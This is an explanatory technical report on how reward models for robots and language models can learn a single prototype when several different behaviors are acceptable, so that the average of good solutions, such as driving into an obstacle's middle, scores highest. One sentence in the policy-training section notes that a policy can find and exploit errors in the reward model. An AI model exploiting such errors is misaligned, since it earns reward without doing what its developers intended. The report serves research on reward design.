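# When many different behaviors are acceptable but the reward model learns a single prototype

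## Rewards, preferences and tasks with several good solutions

A reward model is a learned function that scores behaviors or answers in place of a human judge during training. People cannot grade every attempt a robot or language model makes while it learns, so developers collect a limited number of human judgments and fit a reward model to them. The system being trained is called the policy, and it gives each possible action or answer a probability. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that it earns higher scores.

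Many tasks have several different good solutions. This is a problem for reward models that describe good behavior by one central example, because the center of several good solutions may not be a good solution itself.

Suppose a robot has to get past an obstacle. Let x be the robot's sideways position, in meters, when it draws level with the obstacle. The obstacle extends from x = −0.5 to x = +0.5, so the robot collides anywhere in that range. People steering the robot pass at x = −1 about half the time and at x = +1 the rest. Both are fine, but their average is x = 0, where the robot would hit the middle of the obstacle.

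Robotics researchers have created this situation deliberately. In *Manipulate by Seeing* (2023), a robot had to push a block past an obstacle to a target. Half of the 100 training demonstrations went left and half went right, and a policy that simply imitated them learned to push the block straight ahead. *Learning Navigation from Multimodal Demonstrations with Geometric Candidate Modes* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the same difficulty for a robot that walks through cluttered rooms. On new simulated maps, a network that predicts a single action per observation collided in 80% of trials. Two methods that represent several possible actions collided just as often, so this figure is not clear evidence of averaging. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that their explanation fits the numbers but is not proven for each collision. Both results come from policies that copy demonstrations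 directly, without a reward model.

Language tasks can also have several good answers with worse ones in between. A good opening for a ghost story might introduce a woman who counts her stairs every night and tonight finds one too many, or it might be a dry extract from an insurance claim. A blend of the two could easily be worse than either. Such requests are common. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) sorted real chatbot queries and counted 26,070 that allow many plausible answers and 8,817 that do not. One of their prompts asks for a metaphor about time, and "time is a river" and "time is a weaver" are both reasonable replies.

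### Learning a reward from people

Inverse reinforcement learning works backward from demonstrations. It assumes that the demonstrator was pursuing some reward and searches for one that would make the demonstrated behavior likely. Taken alone, this leaves far too much open, since a reward of zero for everything makes every behavior optimal. One standard way to narrow the search is the maximum-entropy method, which *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) sets out. It assumes that the probability of a trajectory (a whole sequence of states and actions) grows exponentially with its total reward R:

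P(trajectory) = exp(R(trajectory)) / Z

Here Z is the sum of exp(R) over all trajectories, which makes the probabilities add up to one. R is a weighted sum of measured features of the trajectory, and the fitting procedure adjusts the weights until the model's predicted trajectories have the same average features as the demonstrations. The result therefore depends heavily on which features are chosen. In the obstacle example, x averages 0 over the demonstrations, so a robot that always crashes into the middle matches them exactly if x is the only feature. Using |x|, the distance from the center line, rules that robot out because the demonstrations average 1.

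The other common source of data is pairwise comparison. An annotator looks at two behaviors or two answers and picks the better one. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, note that people often find this much easier than writing an ideal answer from scratch. To turn choices into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the chance that a person prefers A to B depend only on the difference between their rewards:

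P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

If passing on the left has a reward of 2 and hitting the obstacle has a reward of −1, the difference is 3, and the predicted probability that a person prefers the pass is 1 / (1 + exp(−3)), or about 0.95. If passing on the right also has a reward of 2, the difference between left and right is 0, and the predicted probability of preferring either one is 0.5. Adding 10 to every reward would not change these probabilities, because they depend only on differences in reward, as Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

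Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to make people's choices as probable as possible. Each comparison adds a penalty of −log P(chosen preferred to rejected). With the numbers above, a label that prefers the pass to the collision adds about 0.05, and one that prefers the collision adds about 3.05, so a surprising label has a large effect on the scores.

When a person likes both solutions equally, the effect on the reward model depends on how the developers record that judgment. *RENEW* (2026) applies the Bradley-Terry model to segments of trajectories and labels each pair 1 or 0 to mark the winner, or 0.5 for a tie. A tie pulls the two scores together, because the penalty for a 0.5 label is smallest when they are equal. Language-model annotators may give graded judgments, but according to Lambert the most common practice is to reduce these to one chosen and one rejected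 answer. A tie then shows up only as an even split over many comparisons, and if a pair of answers is compared only once, the reward model is trained to prefer one of them even though the annotator liked both equally.

Some evidence suggests that reward models give different scores to equally good answers. Jiang and colleagues collected 25 human ratings for each of 750 answers to open-ended prompts and compared the average ratings with the scores from six highly ranked reward models. The agreement was clearly weaker among answers that people rated about equally good. Part of that drop is expected, because correlations tend to shrink when the human ratings span a narrow range. But a gap in score matters whatever its cause, because training pushes the policy toward the higher-scoring answer.

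Developers can also combine demonstrations and comparisons. *Robometer*, a general-purpose reward model for robot arms by Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), learned from over a million trajectories on 21 kinds of robot. In an expert demonstration with T frames, frame t gets the progress label t/T, so the label rises steadily to 1. Failed attempts have no such natural label, so for these the model learns to predict which of two trajectories does the task better. Successful detours on the left and on the right both end at 1, and nothing in the labels favors a path between them.

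Once the reward model exists, training the policy is a loop. The policy produces behaviors, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes the high-scoring ones more probable. A widely used optimizer, Proximal Policy Optimization, limits how far a single update can move the policy. For language models there is usually a further restraint, because a policy that strays far from where it began can find and exploit errors in the reward model. The objective, in the form that Liu and colleagues give, is to maximize

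expected reward − τ × KL(policy, reference model)

The reference model is the model that reinforcement learning starts from. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the reference model's, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalized. Varied behavior does not in itself raise the expected reward. With the scores used above, a robot that always passes on the left and one that alternates both earn 2 on average.

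### Embeddings, prototypes and peaks

A reward model usually scores an embedding of a behavior or answer rather than the raw text or video. A neural network converts each behavior or answer into this embedding, a list of numbers, so that similar behaviors lie close together. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, the list has 768 numbers for the smallest GPT-2 and 8,192 for LLaMA 70B, both language models. A final layer then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get one score. For the obstacle, the embedding can be a single number, x.

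A mode is a separate cluster of good behaviors, or a peak of a distribution or reward function. The obstacle demonstrations at −1 and +1 form two modes. In this report, "multimodal" describes data or functions with several modes, though elsewhere in machine learning it usually refers to systems that handle both text and images. A prototype is a single point in embedding space that represents a class of behaviors. A prototype that is an average is called a centroid, and the centroid of the obstacle demonstrations is x = 0. A single-prototype reward increases as a behavior gets closer to one prototype.

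It is tempting to conclude that one reward model, since it gives one number, must have one favorite behavior. That does not follow. Compare two reward functions for the obstacle:

r₁(x) = 2 − 3x²

r₂(x) = 2 − 3(|x| − 1)²

r₁ and r₂ are each a single function that returns one number. r₁ is a single-prototype reward centered on the centroid, and it gives 2 for driving into the middle of the obstacle and −1 for passing at −1 or +1. r₂ has two peaks of equal height, giving 2 at both good positions and −1 in the middle.

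The weighted sum in the final layer does not prevent a reward model from having several peaks either. Multiplied out, r₂ equals −1 + 6|x| − 3x², so if the embedding contains |x| and x², a final layer with weights 6 and −3 produces exactly the right peaks (the constant −1 does not affect comparisons). If the embedding contains only x, the layer can at best prefer "further left" or "further right". Whether a reward model can represent several good solutions therefore depends on the shape of the function and the embedding beneath it, and little on the number of reward models.

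Myers, Bıyık and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings*, call a reward unimodal when one reward function accounts for all the data and multimodal when the data require several. In their sense r₂ is unimodal, although it has two peaks.

Rewards with several peaks are not unusual in robotics. *Reward Conditioned Neural Movement Primitives for Population Based Variational Policy Optimization* (2020) used a task in which the start, two obstacles and the goal all lie on one line, and a single hand-written reward has several maxima, one for each good way through. An older optimizer, REPS, was known to get trapped between those maxima. So even when a reward peaks in the right places, the policy may not end up at one of them.

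### Why there are several modes in the first place

The simplest case is a person who accepts several solutions. Someone who steers the robot left today and right tomorrow may have no preference between the two. *Restoring Noisy Demonstration for Imitation Learning With Diffusion Models* (2025) mentions that demonstrations can vary because a task has several goals that can be reached in any order, or because different paths lead to the same goal. A single reward function is appropriate here if it can have several peaks and the data either record ties or contain enough comparisons to reveal them. The policy can then use any one of the solutions, unless the developers want variety for its own sake.

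Different people may also want different things. Myers and colleagues give the example of a robot that has to put a banana on one of three shelves. The middle shelf is for fruit but is full, so other fruit might fall. The top shelf has some space but holds cooked meals, and the roomy bottom shelf is for toys. People rank these options differently, and more data will not make them agree. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that when annotators disagree in this way, fitting one reward model involves both estimation and settling a conflict between people, usually by a rule that nobody chose. The remedy is either to learn several reward functions and a way to tell which one applies to a given person, or to openly choose a rule for combining them.

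In the remaining case there is one right answer, but it depends on information missing from the reward model's input. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects people's labels but is missing from that input. The term includes the annotator's identity, so it also covers disagreement between people. Circumstances need separate treatment because the same person's preferences can change with them. In an example from Myers and colleagues, a usually timid driver drives more aggressively when in a hurry, and sorting the data by annotator would not help with this. Labels also depend on instructions. One well-known set of comparisons between chatbot answers mixes labels from annotators whom the developers asked to judge helpfulness with labels from others asked to judge harmlessness. The sensible remedy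 in these cases is to supply the missing information or have the system ask for it.

The navigation study by Peng and colleagues shows how easily this case can be mistaken for free choice. The planner that produced the demonstrations had the whole map, while the policy had only a three-by-three-meter square around the robot. Within that square, left and right can look equally good even though only one leads to the goal.

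Pooling comparisons hides these differences. If 100 comparisons of "pass left" with "pass right" split 50 to 50, they could come from one indifferent person choosing at random, two equal groups with firm, opposite preferences, or one person who always picks the side where the door is, if the door is on the left half the time. The Bradley-Terry model fits equal scores in all three cases. Equal scores are correct for the indifferent person, but with the two groups, half the people get the side they did not want, and with the person who follows the door, the robot goes the wrong way half the time.

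To tell the situations apart, developers need to know who gave each label and under what conditions, and to ask the same person more than once. A partial substitute, proposed by Siththaranjan and colleagues, is to have the reward model predict a spread of scores for each item instead of one number. A wide spread is a useful sign of missing information. But as *Pareto-Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context* (2024) argues, a separate spread for each item doesn't track who holds which preference, so the model cannot represent that a person who preferred the left at one obstacle will probably prefer it at the next.

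### Where modes get lost

Modes can disappear in three ways. First, the form of the reward can exclude them. A single-prototype reward fitted to both sides of the obstacle peaks between them, as a short calculation can prove. Second, pooling people's labels can hide them. When one function is fitted to conflicting judgments, it ranks options by how often each beats the others on average (a voting rule known as the Borda count), so an option that a minority strongly favors gets a low score. Third, optimization may lead the policy to put nearly all its probability on one of several good solutions, even though the reward accepts them all. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) traces this outcome, known as mode collapse, to the KL-penalized objective itself at commonly used settings.

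These failures differ in severity. A robot that maximizes r₁ drives into the obstacle. A robot trained on pooled labels from two groups that disagree gets past the obstacle, but on a side that some of the people did not want. Mode collapse under r₂ makes the robot always pass safely on the left, which is harmless unless somebody wants variety or the left side is blocked.

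## When the average of good solutions is a bad solution

Suppose developers have examples of several good solutions and want a reward that rises as new behavior gets closer to them. They could penalize the behavior's average distance from the examples. If the distances are squared, this is the same as penalizing distance from a single point, the average of the examples.

### The averaging identity

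Let z be the embedding of a new behavior, let g₁, …, g_N be the embeddings of the examples, and let c be their average. Then

average of ‖z − gᵢ‖² = ‖z − c‖² + V

Here ‖ ‖ is ordinary length, and V is the average of ‖gᵢ − c‖², which measures how widely the examples spread around their own average. To derive this, write z − gᵢ as (z − c) + (c − gᵢ) and square it:

‖z − gᵢ‖² = ‖z − c‖² + 2(z − c)·(c − gᵢ) + ‖c − gᵢ‖²

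When we average over the examples, the middle term vanishes because the differences c − gᵢ average to zero by the definition of c. The last term becomes V, which does not contain z, so it doesn't affect which behavior scores highest. Rewarding closeness to all the examples is therefore the same as rewarding closeness to their centroid.

In the obstacle example, the good positions are −1 and +1, the centroid is 0, and V is 1, so the mean squared distance is x² + 1. This mean is 2 for a robot that passes at +1 (squared distances of 0 and 4) and 1 for a robot that drives into the obstacle at 0 (squared distances of 1 and 1), so the collision gets the better score. The reward r₁(x) = 2 − 3x² from the previous section is the same reward on another scale, since it equals 5 − 3(x² + 1).

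Collecting more demonstrations does not help, because the centroid settles at the average of what people do. The centroid falls outside the obstacle only if more than 75% of the demonstrations go to one side. With 80% on the left, c is −0.6, and a robot that maximizes the reward clears the obstacle by 10 centimeters. But the reward still ranks some crashes above good passes. A crash at x = −0.4 is 0.2 from the centroid, while a good pass is 0.4 away on the left and 1.6 away on the right.

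The same arithmetic applies to a policy that predicts one action and minimizes squared error. Its best prediction is the average of the demonstrators' actions.

Plain distance works a little better than squared distance. The mean distance from x to −1 and +1 is 1 everywhere between them, so the collision only ties with the good passes. That advantage disappears with more solutions. If three good solutions lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle whose center is 1 unit from each corner, the mean distance to the three solutions is 1 from the center and 1.15 from each corner.

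The identity also holds for a wider family of measures, the Bregman divergences. Nielsen (2025), in *Curved representational Bregman divergences and their applications*, notes that they include the Kullback-Leibler divergence. Each one starts from a bowl-shaped function F and measures the gap between F at x and the tangent to F at y:

D(x, y) = F(x) − F(y) − ∇F(y)·(x − y)

The Bregman divergence D(x, y) generated by F(x) = ‖x‖² is squared distance. *A Generalized Bias-Variance Decomposition for Bregman Divergences* (2025) proves that the expected divergence splits exactly into a constant and a part that depends on a central point. If the examples are x, the central point is their ordinary average. If they are y, it is the point where ∇F equals the average of ∇F over the examples, which is an average in different coordinates. *Bias-variance decompositions* (2025) describes such exact splits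 as exclusive to this family. Plain distance is outside this family, but the triangle example shows that a reward can peak in the middle even without an exact split.

### Cosine similarity

Developers often compare embeddings of text by angle instead of distance. Cosine similarity is 1 for two embeddings that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. If every embedding has length 1, the cosine is simply the dot product, so averaging over the examples gives

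average of z·gᵢ = z·m = ‖m‖ × cos(z, m)

where m is the average of the examples. The score again depends on the examples only through their average. Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, state the result as a lemma: the best possible embedding is m stretched to length 1, as long as m is not zero.

For two good answers separated by an angle θ, the direction halfway between them scores cos(θ/2), while each good answer scores cos²(θ/2). Since a number between 0 and 1 shrinks when squared, the halfway direction scores higher for any angle between 0° and 180°. At 90° the scores are 0.71 and 0.5. At 180° the two answers cancel out, m is zero, and every possible answer gets the same score. This agrees with the squared-distance result because, as Nielsen points out, half the squared distance between two embeddings of length 1 equals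 1 minus their cosine.

### Rewarding the nearest example

The simplest repair is to measure the distance to the nearest example and ignore the others:

r(x) = −min((x + 1)², (x − 1)²) = −(|x| − 1)²

This is r₂ from the previous section on a different scale, with a peak of 0 at each good position. It no longer penalizes a pass on the left for being far from the passes on the right.

The drawback is that every example becomes a peak of full height, including the bad ones. If one of 100 demonstrators clips the obstacle at x = 0.3, repeating that collision earns 0, as much as a perfect pass. A smoothed version reduces this problem. It places a bell-shaped Gaussian bump of width σ on each example and averages the bumps:

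s(x) = ½ exp(−(x + 1)² / 2σ²) + ½ exp(−(x − 1)² / 2σ²)

One bad example in 100 now adds at most 0.01 to the score. But the developers have to choose σ, and a poor choice brings the averaging failure back. By symmetry, s has zero slope at x = 0, so the middle is either a dip or a peak. The curvature there is a positive number times (1/σ⁴ − 1/σ²), so the middle is a dip only if σ is below 1. The smoothed reward therefore has two peaks only if σ is less than half the distance between the two solutions.

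Even two peaks may not be enough, because overlapping bumps pull each other's peaks inward. Setting the slope to zero gives x = tanh(x/σ²), with these solutions:

| Width σ | Position of the peaks | What happens at a peak |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 and +1.00 | The robot gets past |
| 0.8 | −0.88 and +0.88 | The robot gets past |
| 0.96 | −0.47 and +0.47 | The robot hits the obstacle |
| 1 or more | 0 | The robot hits the obstacle |

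When σ is between about 0.954 and 1, the reward has two peaks, both inside the obstacle. A very small σ doesn't work either. At σ = 0.1, the score halfway from the center to a good position is about 0.000002, so a robot that starts there has almost nothing to guide it.

When the width σ is large, the smoothed reward turns into the average-distance reward. Because exp(−u) is close to 1 − u when u is small, the score is approximately 1 − (x² + 1)/(2σ²), which contains the same x² + 1 as before.

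Smoothing also makes the reward depend on how common a behavior is. If 90 demonstrators go left, 10 go right, and the bumps are narrow, the left peak is nine times as high as the right one, even if both sides are equally good. The nearest-example reward gives both peaks the same height.

### When the average is safe

The average of good solutions is always good if the set of acceptable solutions is convex, meaning that the straight line between any two acceptable points contains only acceptable points. If a robot may stop anywhere in a bay from x = −0.3 to x = +0.3, demonstrations at the two ends average to the middle of the bay, which is also acceptable. Around the obstacle, the acceptable positions form two separate pieces, so their average may be unacceptable. The same can happen with a single connected piece if it bends. For example, the average of several positions on a road that circles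 a lake may be in the water.

Without convexity, the average can still be good by luck, for example if the obstacle has a gate in the middle. Convexity guarantees only that the highest-scoring point is acceptable, not that the whole ranking is right. If every position in a corridor 10 meters long and 1 meter wide is acceptable, the center is a good prototype. But a spot 1 meter to the side of the center, behind the wall, is closer to it than either end of the corridor is, and so scores higher. A policy that has not yet reached the peak could be rewarded for going through the wall.

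Whether a set is convex depends on what the numbers describe. The positions that avoid the obstacle do not form a convex set, but the policies that never collide do, if each policy is written as the robot's probabilities of going left, straight and right. The two kinds of demonstration are then (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Their average, (0.5, 0, 0.5), is a policy that goes left or right with equal probability and always gets past the obstacle.

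Averaging is also safe if the embedding places all good solutions at nearly the same point and bad ones farther away. With |x| as the embedding, left and right both become 1, the centroid is 1, and the single-prototype reward −(|x| − 1)² peaks at both solutions. Developers can quickly check whether the good examples nearly coincide by computing V, the constant in the identity, which is close to zero when they do. A low V is not sufficient by itself because V doesn't measure where the bad behaviors are. XIRL, for robots, and Latent-GRPO, for language models, both measure distance to one center, so they depend on the embedding meeting both conditions.

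Such an embedding discards the difference between left and right, so the developers cannot later use it to train a robot for someone who wants only the left.

### When nothing exists at the average

A robot can usually reach the average of two positions. If it cannot, the reachable behavior closest to the average scores highest, whether or not it is good, because V in the identity is constant. Nielsen proves a general form of this for Bregman divergences, in which the best allowed point is the projection of the average onto the allowed set. If a barrier keeps the robot out of the obstacle, the best-scoring positions are right against the barrier, at −0.5 and +0.5, while people drive at −1 and +1.

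Text is usually like this. "Time is a river" and "time is a weaver" have no midpoint. We can average their embeddings, but there may be no sentence with the resulting embedding. The reward is then highest for the actual answer closest to the average, which could be an awkward blend of the two metaphors, a bland remark about time, or one of the original metaphors, depending on the embedding and on what the model can write.

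Average similarity favors vague answers when there are many different good ones. Suppose four good answers have perpendicular embeddings. Each has a cosine of 1 with itself and 0 with the other three, so its average similarity to the four is 0.25. A vague answer with a cosine of 0.3 to each of the four averages 0.3, so it scores higher than any of the good answers.

Some answers have enough structure to be averaged, and Tomov and colleagues use this to build new answers out of a model's samples. If a question asks for a list, they treat each sample as a set and keep every item that appears in at least half of the samples. This works well when the samples are imperfect versions of one correct list, but it can fail badly when they are alternative correct lists. If a third of the samples name only A, a third only B and a third only C, no item reaches one half and the combined answer is empty.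 Under a measure that instead counts an answer as right only if it matches exactly, the best choice is the most common answer rather than a blend.

*Structure-Conditional Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Eikema, Rutkiewicz and Giulianelli, 2025) studies a method that samples many answers and outputs the one with the highest average similarity to the rest. In one example, a customer complains about a Wi-Fi router, and the prompt asks the model to write either troubleshooting steps or an email requesting a replacement, but not both. The method picked an answer that blended the two, offering some steps and a line to send to the store.

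To see how common such distortions are, Eikema and colleagues generated answers in 3,000 contexts, with 25 answers of each type. The types differed in purpose (such as asking or informing), emotion or format. The researchers then checked whether the method's choice was also the most representative answer of its own type. It was in only 36.3% of cases with one common similarity score, BERTScore, and 48.3% with another, BLEURT. That is far better than the 4% expected from a random pick among 25, but answers of other types still often changed the outcome. Few of the candidates should have been blends, because the researchers had asked the model for one type at a time. The numbers probably reflect what happened at the barrier, where the choice stayed inside one cluster but moved toward the others.

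Ignoring dissimilar answers, much as the nearest-example reward does, reduced the problem. Two methods that took the type of answer into account raised the percentages by 28 to 39 points. On MT-Bench, a test of how well chatbots follow instructions, cutting off low similarities raised the win rate against GPT-4o from 76.3% to 90.0% for single-turn prompts. But MT-Bench has only 80 prompts, and the same change slightly lowered the win rate in two-turn conversations, from 71.3% to 70.0%. These results all come from choosing among finished answers. Training a policy involves a much harder search for high scores, so it is more likely to find a blend if one scores well.

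### Prototypes and linear rewards

A single-prototype reward differs from the linear final layer of an ordinary reward model, though the two are easy to confuse. A linear reward, the weighted sum w·z, has no central best point because moving further along w always raises the score. Its score at the midpoint between two behaviors is exactly the average of their two scores, so the midpoint can never score higher than both. A prototype reward can score the midpoint higher than both, as r₁ does.

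Expanding the square shows how the two are related:

−‖z − c‖² = 2c·z − ‖z‖² − ‖c‖²

The first term is a linear reward with w = 2c, and the last is a constant. The term −‖z‖² makes the score fall beyond the prototype. If the network scales every embedding to the same length, this term is also constant, and the prototype reward ranks behaviors exactly as the linear one does. With length fixed, a linear reward has a best direction, and if w is the average of the good examples, the averaging failure returns. Developers normally fit w to comparisons between better and worse behaviors, so it need not point toward that average.

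Linear rewards have a different weakness. If x is the only feature and its weight is positive, passing at x = 50 earns a higher reward than passing at x = 1.

### Averaging reward functions instead of behaviors

In inverse reinforcement learning, a "reward centroid" is an average of reward functions rather than of behaviors. Many reward functions can explain the same demonstrations, and *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) averages them within certain bounds.

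This average is safe in the environment where the demonstrations took place, because the set of explanations is convex. Suppose two reward functions make the demonstrator's policy optimal, so that no other policy earns more under either one. A policy's total reward under the average of the two functions is the average of its totals under each, so no other policy can earn more under the average either. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) describes the set as a polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents.

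Lazzati and Metelli also consider two models in which the demonstrator chooses better actions more often but not always. In both, every explanation consists of a fixed term, which depends on the demonstrator's probabilities, and a term that is linear in a freely chosen list of state values. Averaging two explanations only averages the state values, so these sets of explanations are also convex. For all three models, they prove that any policy that is optimal under the centroid is also optimal under the demonstrator's true reward if the model of the demonstrator is correct.

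The centroid can also keep several modes. Under the maximum-entropy model, it equals, up to scale, the logarithm of the probability that the demonstrator takes each action. If a demonstrator goes left 49% of the time, right 49% and straight ahead 2%, then left and right each get a reward of −0.71, while going straight, which causes a collision, gets −3.91.

The guarantee no longer holds when the environment changes. Reward functions that have the same best policy in one environment can have different best policies in another, where the centroid is only a compromise between them. In one simulation, Lazzati and Metelli reversed the direction in which each arrow action moved the agent on a small grid. The policy they obtained from the centroid largely repeated the demonstrator's old actions.

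The guarantee also does not cover reward functions that explain different people's behavior. If one person's reward is −(x + 1)² and another's is −(x − 1)², their average is −x² − 1, which is highest at x = 0, so the robot again ends up in the middle of the obstacle.

Kim and colleagues combine demonstrators by finding all the reward functions that could explain each one's behavior and keeping those that explain all of them. If one demonstrator always passes on the left, the other always passes on the right, and both are optimal, the remaining rewards all make left and right equally good. A reward that is the same everywhere also qualifies, so the method needs another rule to pick a useful reward.

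Their experiments deal with incomplete knowledge rather than a choice between good solutions, but they show what pooling can lose. On a grid with 20 shortcuts, each of 20 demonstrators knew only one. For each learned reward, the researchers measured how far the truly best policy fell short of the highest return possible under that reward. The average shortfall was 0.550 with a maximum-entropy reward fitted to the pooled data. Intersecting the sets reduced it to 0.043.

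### Evidence from image classification

The clearest older test of single prototypes comes from few-shot image classification, where a system sees a handful of labeled images from each class and has to classify new ones. A prototypical network averages the embeddings of each class's labeled images and assigns a new image to the class with the closest average. *Infinite Mixture Prototypes for Few-Shot Learning* (Allen, Shelhamer and colleagues, 2019) lets each class have several prototypes. The method starts with one average per class, then goes through the labeled images and adds a prototype whenever an image is too far from all the existing ones in its class. It then recalculates the prototypes and classifies each new image by the closest one. "Infinite" means that the number of prototypes has no fixed limit.

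They tested this on Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In the main test, the system had to tell 10 alphabets apart after seeing one image each of 10 characters per alphabet. An alphabet is a class with many modes, since its letters can look nothing alike. Using one prototype per alphabet gave 65.2% accuracy, and using several gave 92.0%, a gain of almost 27 points (rounded down to 25 in the abstract). Keeping every example and using the nearest one gave 92.4%, so the improvement came from giving up the single average, and clustering added nothing here. When the classes were individual characters, with five labeled images each, one prototype and several both gave 98.6%.

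A linear method, MAML, did no better than the single prototypes. It learns a starting point from which a network can adapt quickly, and it got 61.9% on the alphabets. This fits the algebra of the two rewards. When a classifier compares squared distances to two prototypes, the ‖z‖² terms cancel and leave a linear rule.

These results show that a single average can describe a varied class poorly. They do not show how a policy would behave if it were trained with such an average as its reward, because a classifier compares classes and does not search for the highest-scoring image.

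Allen and colleagues also tested whether training can solve the problem by moving all the modes of a class together. They trained on 40% of the characters in each alphabet and tested on the rest. With one prototype per alphabet, accuracy was 92.4% on the characters used in training and 77.7% on the new ones. With several prototypes per alphabet, it was 99.0% and 94.9%. The single-prototype network had largely learned to group the training characters, but the grouping did not generalize well to new ones. A reward model that relies on its embedding to bring good solutions together could have the same weakness when a policy finds a solution that was not in the training examples.

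Training toward one prototype can also damage the embedding. Networks trained only to recognize alphabets had to recognize individual characters from one labeled image each. The single-prototype network scored 82.1% and the multi-prototype network scored 95.4%. With one image per character, both methods have only one prototype per character, so the difference must come from the embeddings.

A model given several prototypes may still use only one. Afrasiyabi, Lalonde and Gagné (2020), in *Mixture-based Feature Space Learning for Few-shot Image Classification*, trained the prototypes together with the network. When they trained only by matching each image to its closest prototype, one prototype usually ended up with all the images in a class. They had to add a second training objective to keep the others in use.

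## Reward functions that measure distance to one center

Researchers have trained both robots and language models with rewards that measure distance to one center. Whether such a reward is safe depends on its embedding, and the embeddings vary widely in how much of the difference between good solutions they remove.

### XIRL and the average final frame

*XIRL* (Zakka, Zeng and colleagues, 2021) trained simulated robots on videos of agents with different bodies doing the same task. Copying movements does not work in this setting. To put five pens in a cup, a person would probably scoop them all up by hand, while a two-fingered gripper might have to move them one at a time. XIRL therefore learns a reward from the videos, and each robot uses it to learn its own movements by reinforcement learning.

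A neural network φ, the encoder, turns each video frame into 32 numbers. The goal g is the average embedding of the last frames of all the demonstrations, and the reward in state s is

r(s) = −‖φ(s) − g‖² / κ

where κ is a scaling constant. This is a single-prototype reward whose prototype is the centroid of the final frames.

The encoder learns without labels through temporal cycle-consistency. For frame t of one video, the method computes a counterpart in a second video by averaging the second video's frame embeddings, with weights proportional to exp(−squared distance) so that the closest frames dominate. The same weighting, applied from the counterpart back to the first video, gives an expected frame number. The loss is the squared difference between this number and t. To make the loss small, the encoder has to represent how far the task has progressed, because progress is what videos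 of different agents have in common.

The main test was a two-dimensional sweeping task in which an agent pushes three objects into a marked zone. The four agents were a short, a medium and a long stick, and a gripper with two arms. Each supplied 1,000 demonstrations. The long stick could sweep up all three objects at once, while the short stick and the gripper often moved them one at a time, and the gripper's demonstrations were on average more than twice as long. Zakka and colleagues trained the encoder on three agents and used the resulting reward to train the fourth. XIRL did clearly better than the other learned rewards, and in some cases the agent learned faster than with the true reward, which was the fraction of objects in the zone at the end. All policy training was in simulation.

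The different routes cause no problem here because the average includes only the last frames. One long sweep and three short trips both end with the objects in the same zone.

If there were two acceptable zones, left and right, g would still be a good goal as long as the encoder gave both endings the same embedding. But cycle-consistency does not require this. The embeddings of the left-zone videos could run along one line and those of the right-zone videos along a parallel line at distance c. Every squared distance between a left frame and a right frame would then contain the same extra c², which multiplies all the weights by exp(−c²). This factor cancels when the method scales the weights to add up to one, so the loss is the same whether c is 0 or 10. If c is 2, the goal lies midway between the lines, 1 away from every finished sweep. A robot that left the objects between the zones could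 then score higher than one that finished the job, if the encoder placed that state near the goal. The sweeping task has only one zone, so it could not reveal this problem.

An embedding can also place states close together that should be far apart. Mattson, Aribandi and Brown (2024), in *Representation Alignment from Human Feedback for Cross-Embodiment Reward Learning from Mixed-Quality Demonstrations*, repeated the sweeping task with demonstrations of varying quality, many of which left objects outside the zone. The agent trained with XIRL's reward could not get any object close to the zone. The researchers had averaged the goal from states they knew to be successful, so the goal did not cause the failure. They attribute it to cycle-consistency, which matches endings with endings, including the endings of failed attempts. In one failed attempt they plotted, the learned reward still rose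 sharply at the end.

Mattson and colleagues also point out that the formula restricts very little if the encoder learns from people's preferences together with the reward. Writing φ(s) as φ′(s) + g, where φ′ can be any function, turns the reward into −‖φ′(s)‖², which no longer contains the goal g. In the obstacle example, φ′(x) = |x| − 1 gives −(|x| − 1)², which peaks on both sides. When they trained the encoder and reward together, the results were almost the same as with an ordinary reward model that has no goal. A single center is a real restriction only when something other than judgments of good and bad determines the embedding, as in XIRL.

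In *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding*, Schaffer, Elkhayat and colleagues (2026) propose a robot reward that avoids comparing attempts with a single average. They would keep a bank of embeddings of successful final camera images and score each new attempt as exp(−d/τ), where d is its average squared distance to the k nearest embeddings and τ sets how fast the score falls as d grows. They chose a bank so that different acceptable object positions would not have to share "one visual prototype". However, if k is the size of the whole bank, the averaging identity means the score again depends only on distance from a single center. With two acceptable positions and five examples of each, any k above 5 mixes the two. Schaffer and colleagues have not yet trained a policy with this reward. They hope to improve on their imitation-trained robot, which puts a cube into a container in 28 of 50 trials.

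### Latent-GRPO and the center of a model's own answers

For language models, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Silence the Judge*, use distance to a center in place of an answer key. Their method, Latent-GRPO, builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). In GRPO the model writes a group of answers to each prompt, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more likely. The scores usually come from a rule that checks the final answer or from another language model acting as judge. Latent-GRPO computes them as follows:

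1. The model writes eight answers. For each one, the method takes the final hidden state, which is the list of numbers in the network's last layer at the answer's last token (a token is a word or part of a word).
2. It scales each of these embeddings to length 1, so that only direction counts.
3. It averages the eight embeddings and scales the average to length 1. This is the first center.
4. It measures each answer's distance dᵢ from the center and gives the answer a weight proportional to exp(−dᵢ²/2σ²), where σ is the standard deviation of the eight distances. The weighted average, again scaled to length 1, becomes the new center. Five rounds of this reduce the influence of outliers.
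5. The reward is the negative distance to the final center, rescaled so that the closest answer gets 1 and the farthest gets 0.

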